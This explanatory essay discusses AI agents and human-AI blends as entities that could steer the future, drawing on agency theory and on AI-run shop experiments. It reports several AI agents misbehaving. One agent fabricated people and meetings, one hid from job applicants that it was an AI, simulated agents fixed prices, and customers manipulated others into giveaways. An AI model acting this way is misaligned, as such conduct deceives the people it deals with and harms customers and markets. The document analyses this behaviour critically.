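# AI agents and human-AI combinations as entities that steer the future

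## What it means to steer the future, and what an agent is made of

An actor steers the future when its actions bring the world closer to what it wants, and the outcome would have been different if it had wanted something else. A person building a house steers in this sense, as does a government running a vaccination campaign. So far, only people and groups of people have steered on a large scale. In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas (2024) argued that artificial intelligence could change this. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions themselves to pursue a goal over many steps, might join the humans who steer or replace them. Some combinations of humans and AI, such as a company that delegates its planning to AI services but leaves some judgements to people, might also be a new kind of steering entity, distinct from the people and software inside it.

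Neither claim is easy to test as it stands, because both depend on what steering the future would involve and on what makes something an agent. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas explain steering at some length but mostly take the meaning of "agent" for granted.

### From blind forces to deliberate steering

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas treat a force's share in the best explanation of a period as a rough guide to how much it shaped that period. An explanation of the world ten billion years ago would involve physics, such as galaxies forming and supernovas producing heavy metals. For ten million years ago, it would involve biological evolution, and for ten thousand years ago, when farming was taking hold, culture and the spread of ideas. None of these forces ever stopped. The laws of physics applied to dinosaurs, for example, but physics is a poor way to explain dinosaurs.

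Each force gave rise to the next without any foresight of what would follow. Evolution searches one step at a time and cannot plan, even though it consistently optimises for genetic fitness. Early culture also developed without foresight, although it consisted of people who could each plan. People made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria, because the practice worked and others copied it. In a modern example, markets turned many separate wishes to eat meat into factory farming, which many people find repugnant and nobody chose as a whole. People did choose their laws and political institutions, but these are hard to change and continue to operate in circumstances their founders never imagined.

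Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use "deliberate steering" to mean effort on behalf of large-scale preferences that looks far enough ahead to anticipate how future forces will interact. Most planning falls short of this. Planning a construction project, for example, takes foresight, but only about a building. The framing of the US constitution, the campaign to abolish slavery and the founding of the United Nations come closer, and they count these as real attempts to shape the world. All three had important consequences that nobody expected, and their success or failure did not depend simply on how many people supported them or how competently. Some deliberate steering therefore already exists, but it does not yet determine how the future goes.

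It could come to decide, they argue, if an agent or a coalition of agents with sufficient power met three conditions:

- foresight good enough to understand and shape the emergence of new forces;
- real concern for long-term consequences;
- the ability to coordinate, so as to carry out what they judge to be good.

The phrase "with sufficient power" is in effect a fourth condition. It matters because a farsighted and well-run monastery might meet the other three and still lack the power to steer the future. The world as a whole currently falls far short on foresight, concern and coordination. The Choice Transition is the proposed shift after which deliberate steering decides which new forces may come to shape the world. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think it very likely to happen at some point, for some agent, though they allow that the world might always be too complex for anyone to foresee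 well enough. The shift would not require omnipotence or a single ruler, and a liberal democracy with a well enough informed electorate could have gone through it.

They claim that such a shift would probably never be reversed. Biological evolution couldn't anticipate culture, so it couldn't prevent culture from overtaking it. A dominant steering force could anticipate potential successors and allow only the ones it endorsed. It would also need some control over forces arising inside itself, such as new factions. As long as it kept both kinds of control, only something from outside, such as an alien invasion, could dislodge it. Those who steered might give up control voluntarily, but the authors think this is unlikely because power is useful for almost any goal.

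A reader who commented under *The Choice Transition* thought it understates the difficulty of making deliberate steering permanent. The reader argued that the earlier forces, except perhaps physics, are all forms of Darwinian competition, so permanent steering would require controlling all competition, including competition among ideas in the steerers' own deliberations. Learning itself may need variation and selection, in which case any civilisation that still wants to improve at something leaves room for blind power-seeking. This seems a good objection to the claim that deliberate steering could last forever. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that someone could steer deliberately and dominate for a very long time, which is enough to make it matter who does the steering.

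### Where AI comes in

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see six ways in which AI may matter for the transition:

1. It could improve foresight, by helping people to understand the effects of their actions and to find plans that serve long-term goals.
2. It could improve coordination. AI proxies could negotiate on behalf of people or organisations and bring back finished agreements for approval, and a negotiating system that its users delete afterwards could handle secrets without leaking them.
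3. AI agents could themselves be among the entities that steer.
4. It could centralise power. Rulers who no longer need workers have less reason to share power with them, and a small group could manage a large domain in detail without deputies whom it cannot fully trust.
5. It could strengthen competitive forces that leave no room for deliberate steering at all.
6. Automated research could make all of this happen quickly.

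Most of these concern the conditions under which anyone could steer. Only the third is directly about what does the steering, and it gets about 140 words in an essay of several thousand. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas observe there that humans and groups of humans currently do whatever steering there is. AI agents, created deliberately or by accident, could end up in control of some or all of the future. In the classic stories about misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend), such agents also seize power, and humans keep no meaningful control over any part of the future.

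Besides "pure AI agents", the paper suggests there could plausibly be "blended agents", which take some of their agency from humans and some from AI systems. Some of these might best count as "augmented humans", with the AI merely improving what the person can do. Others might be more complex. The paper's one example is a corporation or government that combines AI planning with some human judgement, which perhaps "would better be regarded as a new kind of steering entity".

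The passage offers the idea of a new steering entity only as a suggestion, and nearly every claim in it is qualified with "could", "might" or "perhaps". It gives no rule for telling an augmented human from a new entity, so anyone who wants to assess the idea needs a definition of agency from elsewhere. It also names no actual organisation that qualifies. The essay's later list of who might end up steering includes a single AI, a coalition of AI systems and a broad coalition of humans with superintelligent assistants, but no corporation that plans with AI.

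### Two ways to recognise an agent

A common informal definition of an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Something is an agent if the easiest way to predict it is to suppose that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them. Humans are the central case, but cats and countries also qualify. The definition readily covers combinations of humans and AI. For example, a company is an agent if an analyst can predict it better by asking what it wants than by tracing what each employee and program does. Similarly, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who study agency through cause and effect, define an agent as a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. They count organisations as examples, and they list as an open problem the question of when a system of agents becomes an agent over and above its members.

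The weakness of the intentional stance is that treating a system as an agent can help predict its behaviour even when that description doesn't match what is going on inside it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a definition that an experiment could in principle check. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it would stay the same if the pipe were widened, so it is not an agent under this definition.

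In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. Because of ice, it goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it heads left, so it chooses right. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will aim left to land on the right. Moving the cheese would also change its choice. These changes of policy are the evidence that the mouse is an agent.

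The same method can identify the agent's goal. If the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. It keeps responding to changes in what determines whether it gets cheese, as long as its choice has any effect on that outcome.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that made it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished program is frozen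 and generally does not. Today's agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their trained parameters are usually frozen too, but if a user tells such an agent that a command now does the opposite of what it did, the agent may well issue a different command. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents partly because humans are easy to inform in this way, and it would be odd to ignore the same fact about a machine.

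Both definitions so far lend themselves to a yes-or-no answer, while later work treats agency as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system's behaviour against a stated goal by estimating, in effect, how likely the system was to do that well by accident. The comparison covers models of behaviour at every level of competence, so a system that pursues a goal clumsily still counts as pursuing it. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) replaces the single scale with a profile of seven capacities, each present to a greater or lesser extent: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about what actions are worth, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner both rank low on this profile, but Chai and Railton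 see little reason to deny that either is an agent. They add that an organised group can be made of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the agents their method finds depend on which variables the modeller includes and in how much detail. This is a further complication for analysing combinations of humans and AI. They illustrate it with a standard design in which one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action would bring, and another, the actor, chooses the action the critic rates highest. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The actor's only goal is a good rating from the critic, and the critic's only goal is for its estimates to match the rewards. In a coarser model, the same system is one agent trying to get reward from the world. Both descriptions are correct. But a model that treats the actor as a mere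 mechanism leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the world at all. A manager who always follows an AI adviser's ratings is in a similar position to the actor, so an analysis that leaves out either the manager or the adviser could go wrong in the same way.

When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Someone who believes in blended agents might reply that this answer is at least sometimes right, but the result cannot serve as evidence for that view, because the proof that the method is correct assumes such cases do not occur.

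### The four parts of agency

A definition that separates agents from non-agents does little to explain who contributes what within an agent. Cotton-Barratt addressed that problem in *Decomposing Agency* (2024), a post published four months before the essay on the transition. It divides agency into four parts, using the example of someone who wants a cup of tea. Wanting the tea is a goal. Knowing where the kettle is and what making tea involves is situational awareness. Working out that one should go downstairs and put the kettle on is planning capacity. Hands and legs provide implementation capacity, the ability to act. Different systems can supply these parts, with some form of connection, which the post calls scaffolding, to pass information between them. An AI agent therefore doesn't have to be a single thing, though it is natural to picture it that way because a human has all four parts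 tangled together in one body.

People have long arranged things this way. In the clearest case, a client describes a situation to a coach who acts as a planning adviser, the coach suggests what to do, and the client does it. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is doing the same. The post describes several other arrangements, which differ in how much the client hands over.

| Arrangement | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Implementation |
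|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client and coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| Firm and its board | Firm | Board | Board | Firm |
| Employer and web designer | Employer | Employer for the purpose, designer for the details | Designer | Designer |
| Patient in a coma and doctor | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

The firm is the oddest row because the legal entity supplies the goal and people do the thinking. A public company has no mind, but it has a goal, to maximise shareholder value, and its board has a duty to plan how to pursue it. The board decides, and the firm then takes the formal action, such as appointing a chief executive. *The Choice Transition* includes an even clearer case in its list of possible steerers, an ideology, which has no cognition of its own but could end up in control if its followers made sure that only reliable followers held power.

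If a company's charter can supply goals to human planners, then a human can supply goals to an AI planner in much the same way. It is less certain that the human's goals will remain the ones that guide the combination. *Decomposing Agency* raises the concern that the planner may have ulterior motives. In principle, planning doesn't require them. A homeowner can work out how to burgle her own house without wanting to be burgled. In practice, it may be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goals of its own, and users may also suspect developers of adding some on purpose. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, the humans who operate AI systems mostly set the goals, while the systems have freedom over sub-goals and the execution of plans. That is still considerable freedom.

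The four parts do not settle where an agent ends. A company pays contractors, who have awareness and plans of their own, and one could count them as inside or outside the company. To settle such cases, a commenter on the post proposed defining an agent as whatever maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings over time, such that the inside and the outside are statistically independent given the state of the boundary. The commenter claimed that anything that persists in this way must be able to learn about its environment. Another reader had looked for the proof and found one example, in one paper, that did not obviously generalise. That reader also pointed out that bacteria in a perfectly uniform environment would eventually lose any machinery for learning and still maintain themselves. The boundary test also seems unlikely to help with companies and governments, because people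 and data pass in and out of them so freely. A year later, one of the post's writers felt that it raised many more questions than it resolved, but it is still usable as a checklist.

### Questions to put to a combination of humans and AI

These ideas suggest four questions about any real or imagined case. Who supplies each of the four parts? How much do each participant's aims affect what happens? Who can overrule whom, and do they ever do it? How far ahead does the whole combination act, and over how wide a range of things?

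An organisation chart and a list of the software in use show much of what an agent is made of. They reveal much less about influence, because a person can hold the formal power to decide while something else determines nearly every decision. One simple way to examine influence is the substitution test, which involves changing the aims of one part, holding the rest fixed, and counting how many outcomes change. It is usually a thought experiment, and nobody has validated it as a measure. Its nearest formal relative is the procedure Kenton and colleagues use to map influence within a system, in which they hold everything constant except two variables, vary one, and check whether the other responds. Their procedure detects whether there is any influence, while the substitution test is meant to estimate how much difference a part's aims make.

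In an example with invented numbers, a manager and an AI planner make 100 decisions together. The planner drafts every decision and the manager signs it. Reversing only the manager's aims would change 20 of the 100 outcomes, while reversing only the planner's would change 70. The planner's aims therefore affect three and a half times as many outcomes, even though the manager formally makes every decision.

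The two figures need not add up to 100, because they are not shares of a fixed total. Suppose 60 outcomes change only when the planner's aims change, ten change only when the manager's aims change, ten change when either participant's aims change, and 20 change in none of these cases. The ten that respond to either participant count towards both figures. The 20 that don't change may be fixed by a law or a supplier's contract, or perhaps they would change only if both participants reversed their aims at once. In a more extreme case, every one of 100 payments needs the consent of both participants, and both currently want to make them. Reversing either one's aims then stops all the payments, so the figures are 100 and 100. If either participant can make the payments alone, reversing one's aims changes nothing because the other still pays. The figures are then 0 and 0, although the two participants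 together control every payment.

The test can mislead because it holds the rest of the system fixed. An AI planner often takes its goal from the manager's instructions. If the planner is held fixed, it keeps pursuing the old goal after the manager's aims change, and he seems to have less influence than he does. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that the agents in a system learn of before they settle how to act from changes that come too late for them to adapt. The substitution test needs the same distinction, so it is worth running twice, first with the planner fixed and then with the manager free to rewrite its instructions once his aims have changed. Suppose that 20 outcomes change in the first run and 85 in the second. Then the manager was steering through the planner all along, and "augmented human" describes the pair well. If the second figure also stays near 20, something other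 than his aims is guiding the planner.

A machine can also influence a person's aims, and a count of decisions will miss this. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a recommender system that learns to maximise clicks predicted by a model of the user. Earlier researchers had judged this design safe because they thought it gave the system no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that if the user model is learned from data on past user behaviour, the system's policy does depend on how its recommendations change people's opinions, so it influences those opinions in a goal-directed way. If a manager's aims slowly shifted towards what the planner can easily deliver, he would still appear in the substitution test to be acting on his own aims.

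Overruling needs its own question because a veto can influence an agent even when no one uses it. In another of their examples, a human may override an agent's actions, and the agent generally does worse if it ignores how the overriding works. An AI planner that knows what its manager rejects will tend to propose what he accepts. If he never refuses a proposal, his judgement may already have shaped the proposals, or he may have stopped reading them. To find out which, we can look at what happens when a bad proposal reaches him.

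Whether an agent steers the future depends partly on its range and foresight. A chess program's aims determine all of its moves but steer nothing beyond the board. Larger cases can be judged by the conditions of the Choice Transition: how far ahead the combination can see, whether anything in it cares about what happens that far off, and whether its parts act together well enough to carry out a plan. A planner whose aims settle 70 of every 100 decisions about next week's stock is steering, but not deliberately in Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's sense.

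## An AI agent that runs a shop

A small shop is a convenient test of whether an AI agent can steer something by itself, because the goal, profit, is simple and the owner can check it every week. Since early 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco firm that tests AI agents, have put agents in charge of vending machines, a boutique and a café. People did the physical work in all of them. Whether any of the agents steered alone depends partly on how much else people did, which is harder to establish.

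### A month in charge of an office fridge

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. According to its written instructions, the model owned a vending machine, its task was to make profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder, and answered customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat service Slack. Claudius could also search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

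Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge, and the instructions listed an hourly fee for their labour. Claudius did not know that its email tool could not send real emails, or that Andon Labs answered when it wrote to a wholesaler. The people who did the agent's physical work therefore also controlled part of what it could know about its own business.

The shop lost money. Anthropic charts the loss without stating a total, and the steepest fall came from metal cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted one too. Much as a shopkeeper would, Claudius started a line of "specialty metal items". But it quoted prices without researching what the cubes would cost, bought a lot of them, and sold them at a loss.

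It was also easy to talk Claudius into discounts. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It seems to have accepted the argument for profit about as easily, and for about as long, as it had accepted the arguments for discounts. Other customers got it to lower prices it had already quoted or to give them free items, including a tungsten cube.

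Claudius also made mistakes when no one was pressuring it. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Another customer pointed out that Claudius was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, but Claudius kept charging for it. In both cases, Claudius learned something that should have changed the decision of anyone who wanted a profit, but it didn't change its own. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, that counts against calling Claudius an agent that pursues profit.

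Claudius did refuse when employees asked for sensitive items or for instructions on making harmful substances. These refusals presumably came from Claude's training, since the goal of profit didn't require them. Anthropic speculates that training the model to be a helpful assistant also made it too willing to grant discounts. If so, the aims Claude acquired in training were stronger than the profit goal in its instructions.

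Claudius also confused itself with a human. On 31 March 2025, it reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, in which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how it ended.

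### Better tools and an AI manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop running with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. By December 2025, when Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Weeks with a loss had become rare, although Anthropic again gives the profits only as a chart. Andon Labs was also running machines with other models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, six models and more than $14,000 in total sales, and states that this figure is not profit.

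In the second phase, Claudius got a system for tracking customers and suppliers, an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered. It still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase.

It also got a manager called Seymour Cash, a second agent built on the same underlying model. Seymour set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of an item. Some nights the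 two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic therefore gives the manager little credit and thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, as one might expect of two copies of the same model. Anthropic thinks procedure mattered more. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions made it research the cost and delivery time first. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but could keep to them. Anthropic also thinks it helped to have a separate agent, Clothius, handle custom clothing and other merchandise while Claudius sold food and drink.

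This ranking is the judgement of the people who ran the shop. They changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents over the same months, and say the phases were not clearly separated. Their colleagues had also begun to tire of asking Claudius for deals, which would have improved the accounts even if nothing else had changed.

The customers who kept trying found new weaknesses. One engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The customer would buy the onions directly in January, without the shop handling them. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the market price was above $0.65, and the customer would pay the shop if it was below. At $0.80, the top of the range Seymour had found, the shop would have owed $60. Neither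 agent raised a concern. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law specifically bans such contracts for onions, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

Customers had already talked Claudius into changing its prices, and in a more serious case they nearly changed who gave it orders. Claudius was holding a vote on what to name the new manager, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it. Someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. The humans who ran the experiment had to step in and give the job back to Seymour.

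Anthropic also lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

### A boutique and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to physical shops with employees. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to make a profit, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish account of reporting by the *New York Times*. Luna found contractors to renovate the shop, interviewed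 applicants, and chose two clerks to work for $22 to $24 an hour.

Luna had much more to decide than Claudius did. It picked a theme of "slow living" for the shop and filled it with books, candles and board games. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* reports that Luna rewrote the staff rules after a security camera showed a clerk using a phone. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* notes that it also chose not to tell some applicants it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them. This is ethically worse than anything Claudius did with its discounts, but it is better evidence of agency, because Luna adjusted what it said based on the effect it expected, to reach a goal.

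The adjustments did not make the shop a competent business. Spider's Web reports that errors in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days, and that Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told the local television station KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000. By September, only $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to a reporter from the news site SFGATE quoted on Slashdot.

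Accounts differ on how much Luna decided. Luna claims in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post the agent wrote itself, that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. This is weak evidence, because Luna is describing its own independence. The SFGATE reporter thought that humans still had to rubber-stamp every decision. Felix, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist", as Slashdot also reports. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. But he also called Luna a decent manager.

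The limits are clearest in employment. Andon Labs is the clerks' legal employer and its team decides personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story from the spring. Luna nevertheless dismissed a worker in August for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna may have made this decision in some sense, but it acted only after being reminded of a relevant policy that it had written and forgotten. If the arrangement from the spring still held, it also needed Andon Labs' agreement.

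The café, in Stockholm, has done worse. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model, manages it. The café started well, with over $4,000 in revenue in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona sold one customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. In under three months, the café's money fell 94%, from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of that may be normal opening costs, since Mona's first list of tasks included a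 $13,000 deposit.

Neither result is strong evidence about AI managers in general, because Andon Labs has no similar shop run by a human for comparison, and many new boutiques and cafés lose money in their first months. Skyfall AI instead had its agent Steve-001 run three existing businesses that the company bought, which at least allows a comparison with how each business did before. In November 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that monthly revenue had grown by 127.7% at one of them, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase. However, an agent can raise revenue by selling at a loss, as Claudius did.

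### How long an agent can hold a course

Before the office shop opened, Andon Labs had published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business, to test whether models could work for long periods without human help. A simulation is faster than a real shop, and anyone can repeat it. In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs, according to a summary by Steel.dev. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then go into a long, irrelevant "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the point at which the model ran out of room for its history, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

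The second version lasts a full simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks. Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, partly because it was poor at resisting other agents acting against it, according to a post on X that Backlist reproduces. Claudius showed much the same weakness in the office.

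In another simulated year, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same busy street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It would be illegal for real shops in the United States to fix prices this way. Claudius had been too nice to make money, but these agents pursued it in ways an honest owner would have stopped. An agent's behavior in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it will pursue its goal in another.

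METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the first shop, at 60 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. In June, it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. Sixteen hours is therefore a minimum for the strongest models.

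A model with a horizon of one hour could run a shop for a month because the horizon describes how long a single task takes a human, and shopkeeping consists mostly of short tasks, such as answering a message or reordering crisps. Claudius could do many of these, but it would make a decision one day, such as ending the discounts, and not stick to it later in the week. A longer horizon might help with this, but METR's figure does not directly measure whether a model sticks to its decisions. The figure is also based on succeeding half the time. An agent that had to complete five 16-hour tasks in a row, each with an even chance of failure, would succeed in only about 3% of attempts. Failures matter less in a shop, because a bad order usually leaves enough money to do better the next day.

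### A pure AI agent or a blend

The four parts of agency give a mixed picture of both Project Vend and Andon Market.

| Part | Project Vend | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Anthropic and Andon Labs set the goal of profit; Claude's training added others | Andon Labs set the goal of profit; Luna chose the kind of shop |
| Situational awareness | Claudius, with corrections from employees | Luna, with corrections from clerks |
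| Planning | Claudius, later with Seymour Cash | Luna, with Andon Labs on staffing |
| Implementation | Claudius for prices and messages, people for purchases and restocking | Luna for orders and payments, clerks and contractors for physical work |

An agent can rely on people for physical work without being a blend. A human shop owner also hires people to stack shelves, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson makes the same distinction, claiming that there are no human "decision-makers" but not that there are no humans. The clerks supply only labour as long as they do what Luna asks, but when Felix decides that an instruction isn't worth following, he is using some of his own judgement.

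The stronger reason to call these shops blends is that people kept stepping in where the agent would otherwise have gone wrong. An employee stopped the onion contract, the organisers removed the false chief executive, and someone reminded Luna of its own policy. In the second phase, a human also had to approve each of Claudius's purchases. Anthropic does not report how often anyone rejected a purchase, so we cannot tell whether this check affected the business or was a formality.

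The substitution test gives different answers for different kinds of decision. If Luna had wanted to promote board games rather than make a profit, the stock and prices would probably have changed a good deal. Changing the clerks' preferences would have made much less difference. On stock and prices, Luna looks like an agent in its own right. But the shop's future depends on the aims of Andon Labs, which could end the experiment and which chooses Luna's model. Petersson told KTVU that the founders would replace the model as better ones came out. A human manager whom the owners could replace overnight, while keeping the name, the notes and the goal, would have little control over the business's future.

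An agent can also influence a shop without steering it. Luna's choices clearly made a difference, but its balance moved steadily away from the profit it was supposed to make. Claudius in its second phase, which had more human checks on what it did, is the better example of steering. That fits Anthropic's conclusion that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, for physical work and to get them out of trouble with customers.

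Running a shop can reveal weaknesses in an agent that would matter at any scale. A manager that shares its subordinate's blind spots would also be a poor safeguard in a ministry, and an agent that customers can persuade to accept a new boss is not safe to put in charge of anything important. A shop reveals much less about whether an agent could gain or keep control against opposition. These experiments almost never required the agent to look more than a few months ahead, and its opponents were mostly colleagues trying to get free snacks. The losses don't show that the danger is remote, because the agent in the first shop was far behind the best models of 2026.

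The experiments are also about to become more varied, as Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that Pion, the platform behind its shops, would be available as a research preview to anyone who wants an agent to run an organisation. In its first report, Anthropic warned that more autonomous AI systems might eventually have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Andon Market is a long way from that. According to the SFGATE reporter, its revenue falls far short of the cost of running the model alone, so Luna can keep trading only while someone else pays for the model.

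## One person working with an AI

In the shops, people kept correcting an AI agent that was nominally in charge. Most people who use AI are in charge themselves, and the AI drafts, advises or calculates. Such a person may be what Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call an augmented human. The term implies that the AI adds ability and that the person's goals still decide what happens. Researchers have tested the first claim in hundreds of experiments but have only begun to test the second.

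### Chess with any help allowed

In freestyle chess, players may use any outside help, including computers, books, club mates and grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*. Former world champion Garry Kasparov started this kind of contest. Players call a team of humans and computers a "centaur".

In June 2005, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first in a series of online freestyle chess tournaments using three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of the grandmasters they faced were rated about 1,000 points higher and also had powerful computers. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would score roughly one point in 300 games. In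 the final, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong human colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5. They won $10,000, as Stephen and Cramton recount in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. Some people suspected Kasparov of secretly helping them, which he denied.

The story became a favourite example of human-AI partnership, and Kasparov later credited the amateurs' method of working with their machines. But the amateurs won by only one game, 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team running Hydra, a dedicated chess machine, won the next tournament. Hydra had missed the quarter-finals in the first tournament.

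By the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, no grandmaster scored the 5.5 points out of eight that were in practice needed to get through the qualifier. Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that a chess program on 32 processors, operated by one man, did better than the human-led teams. But the team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote that program, won the final, and three other centaurs (teams of humans and computers) finished half a point behind. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel gives much of the credit to their opening preparation. People could still help at that time, especially if they knew the machines well.

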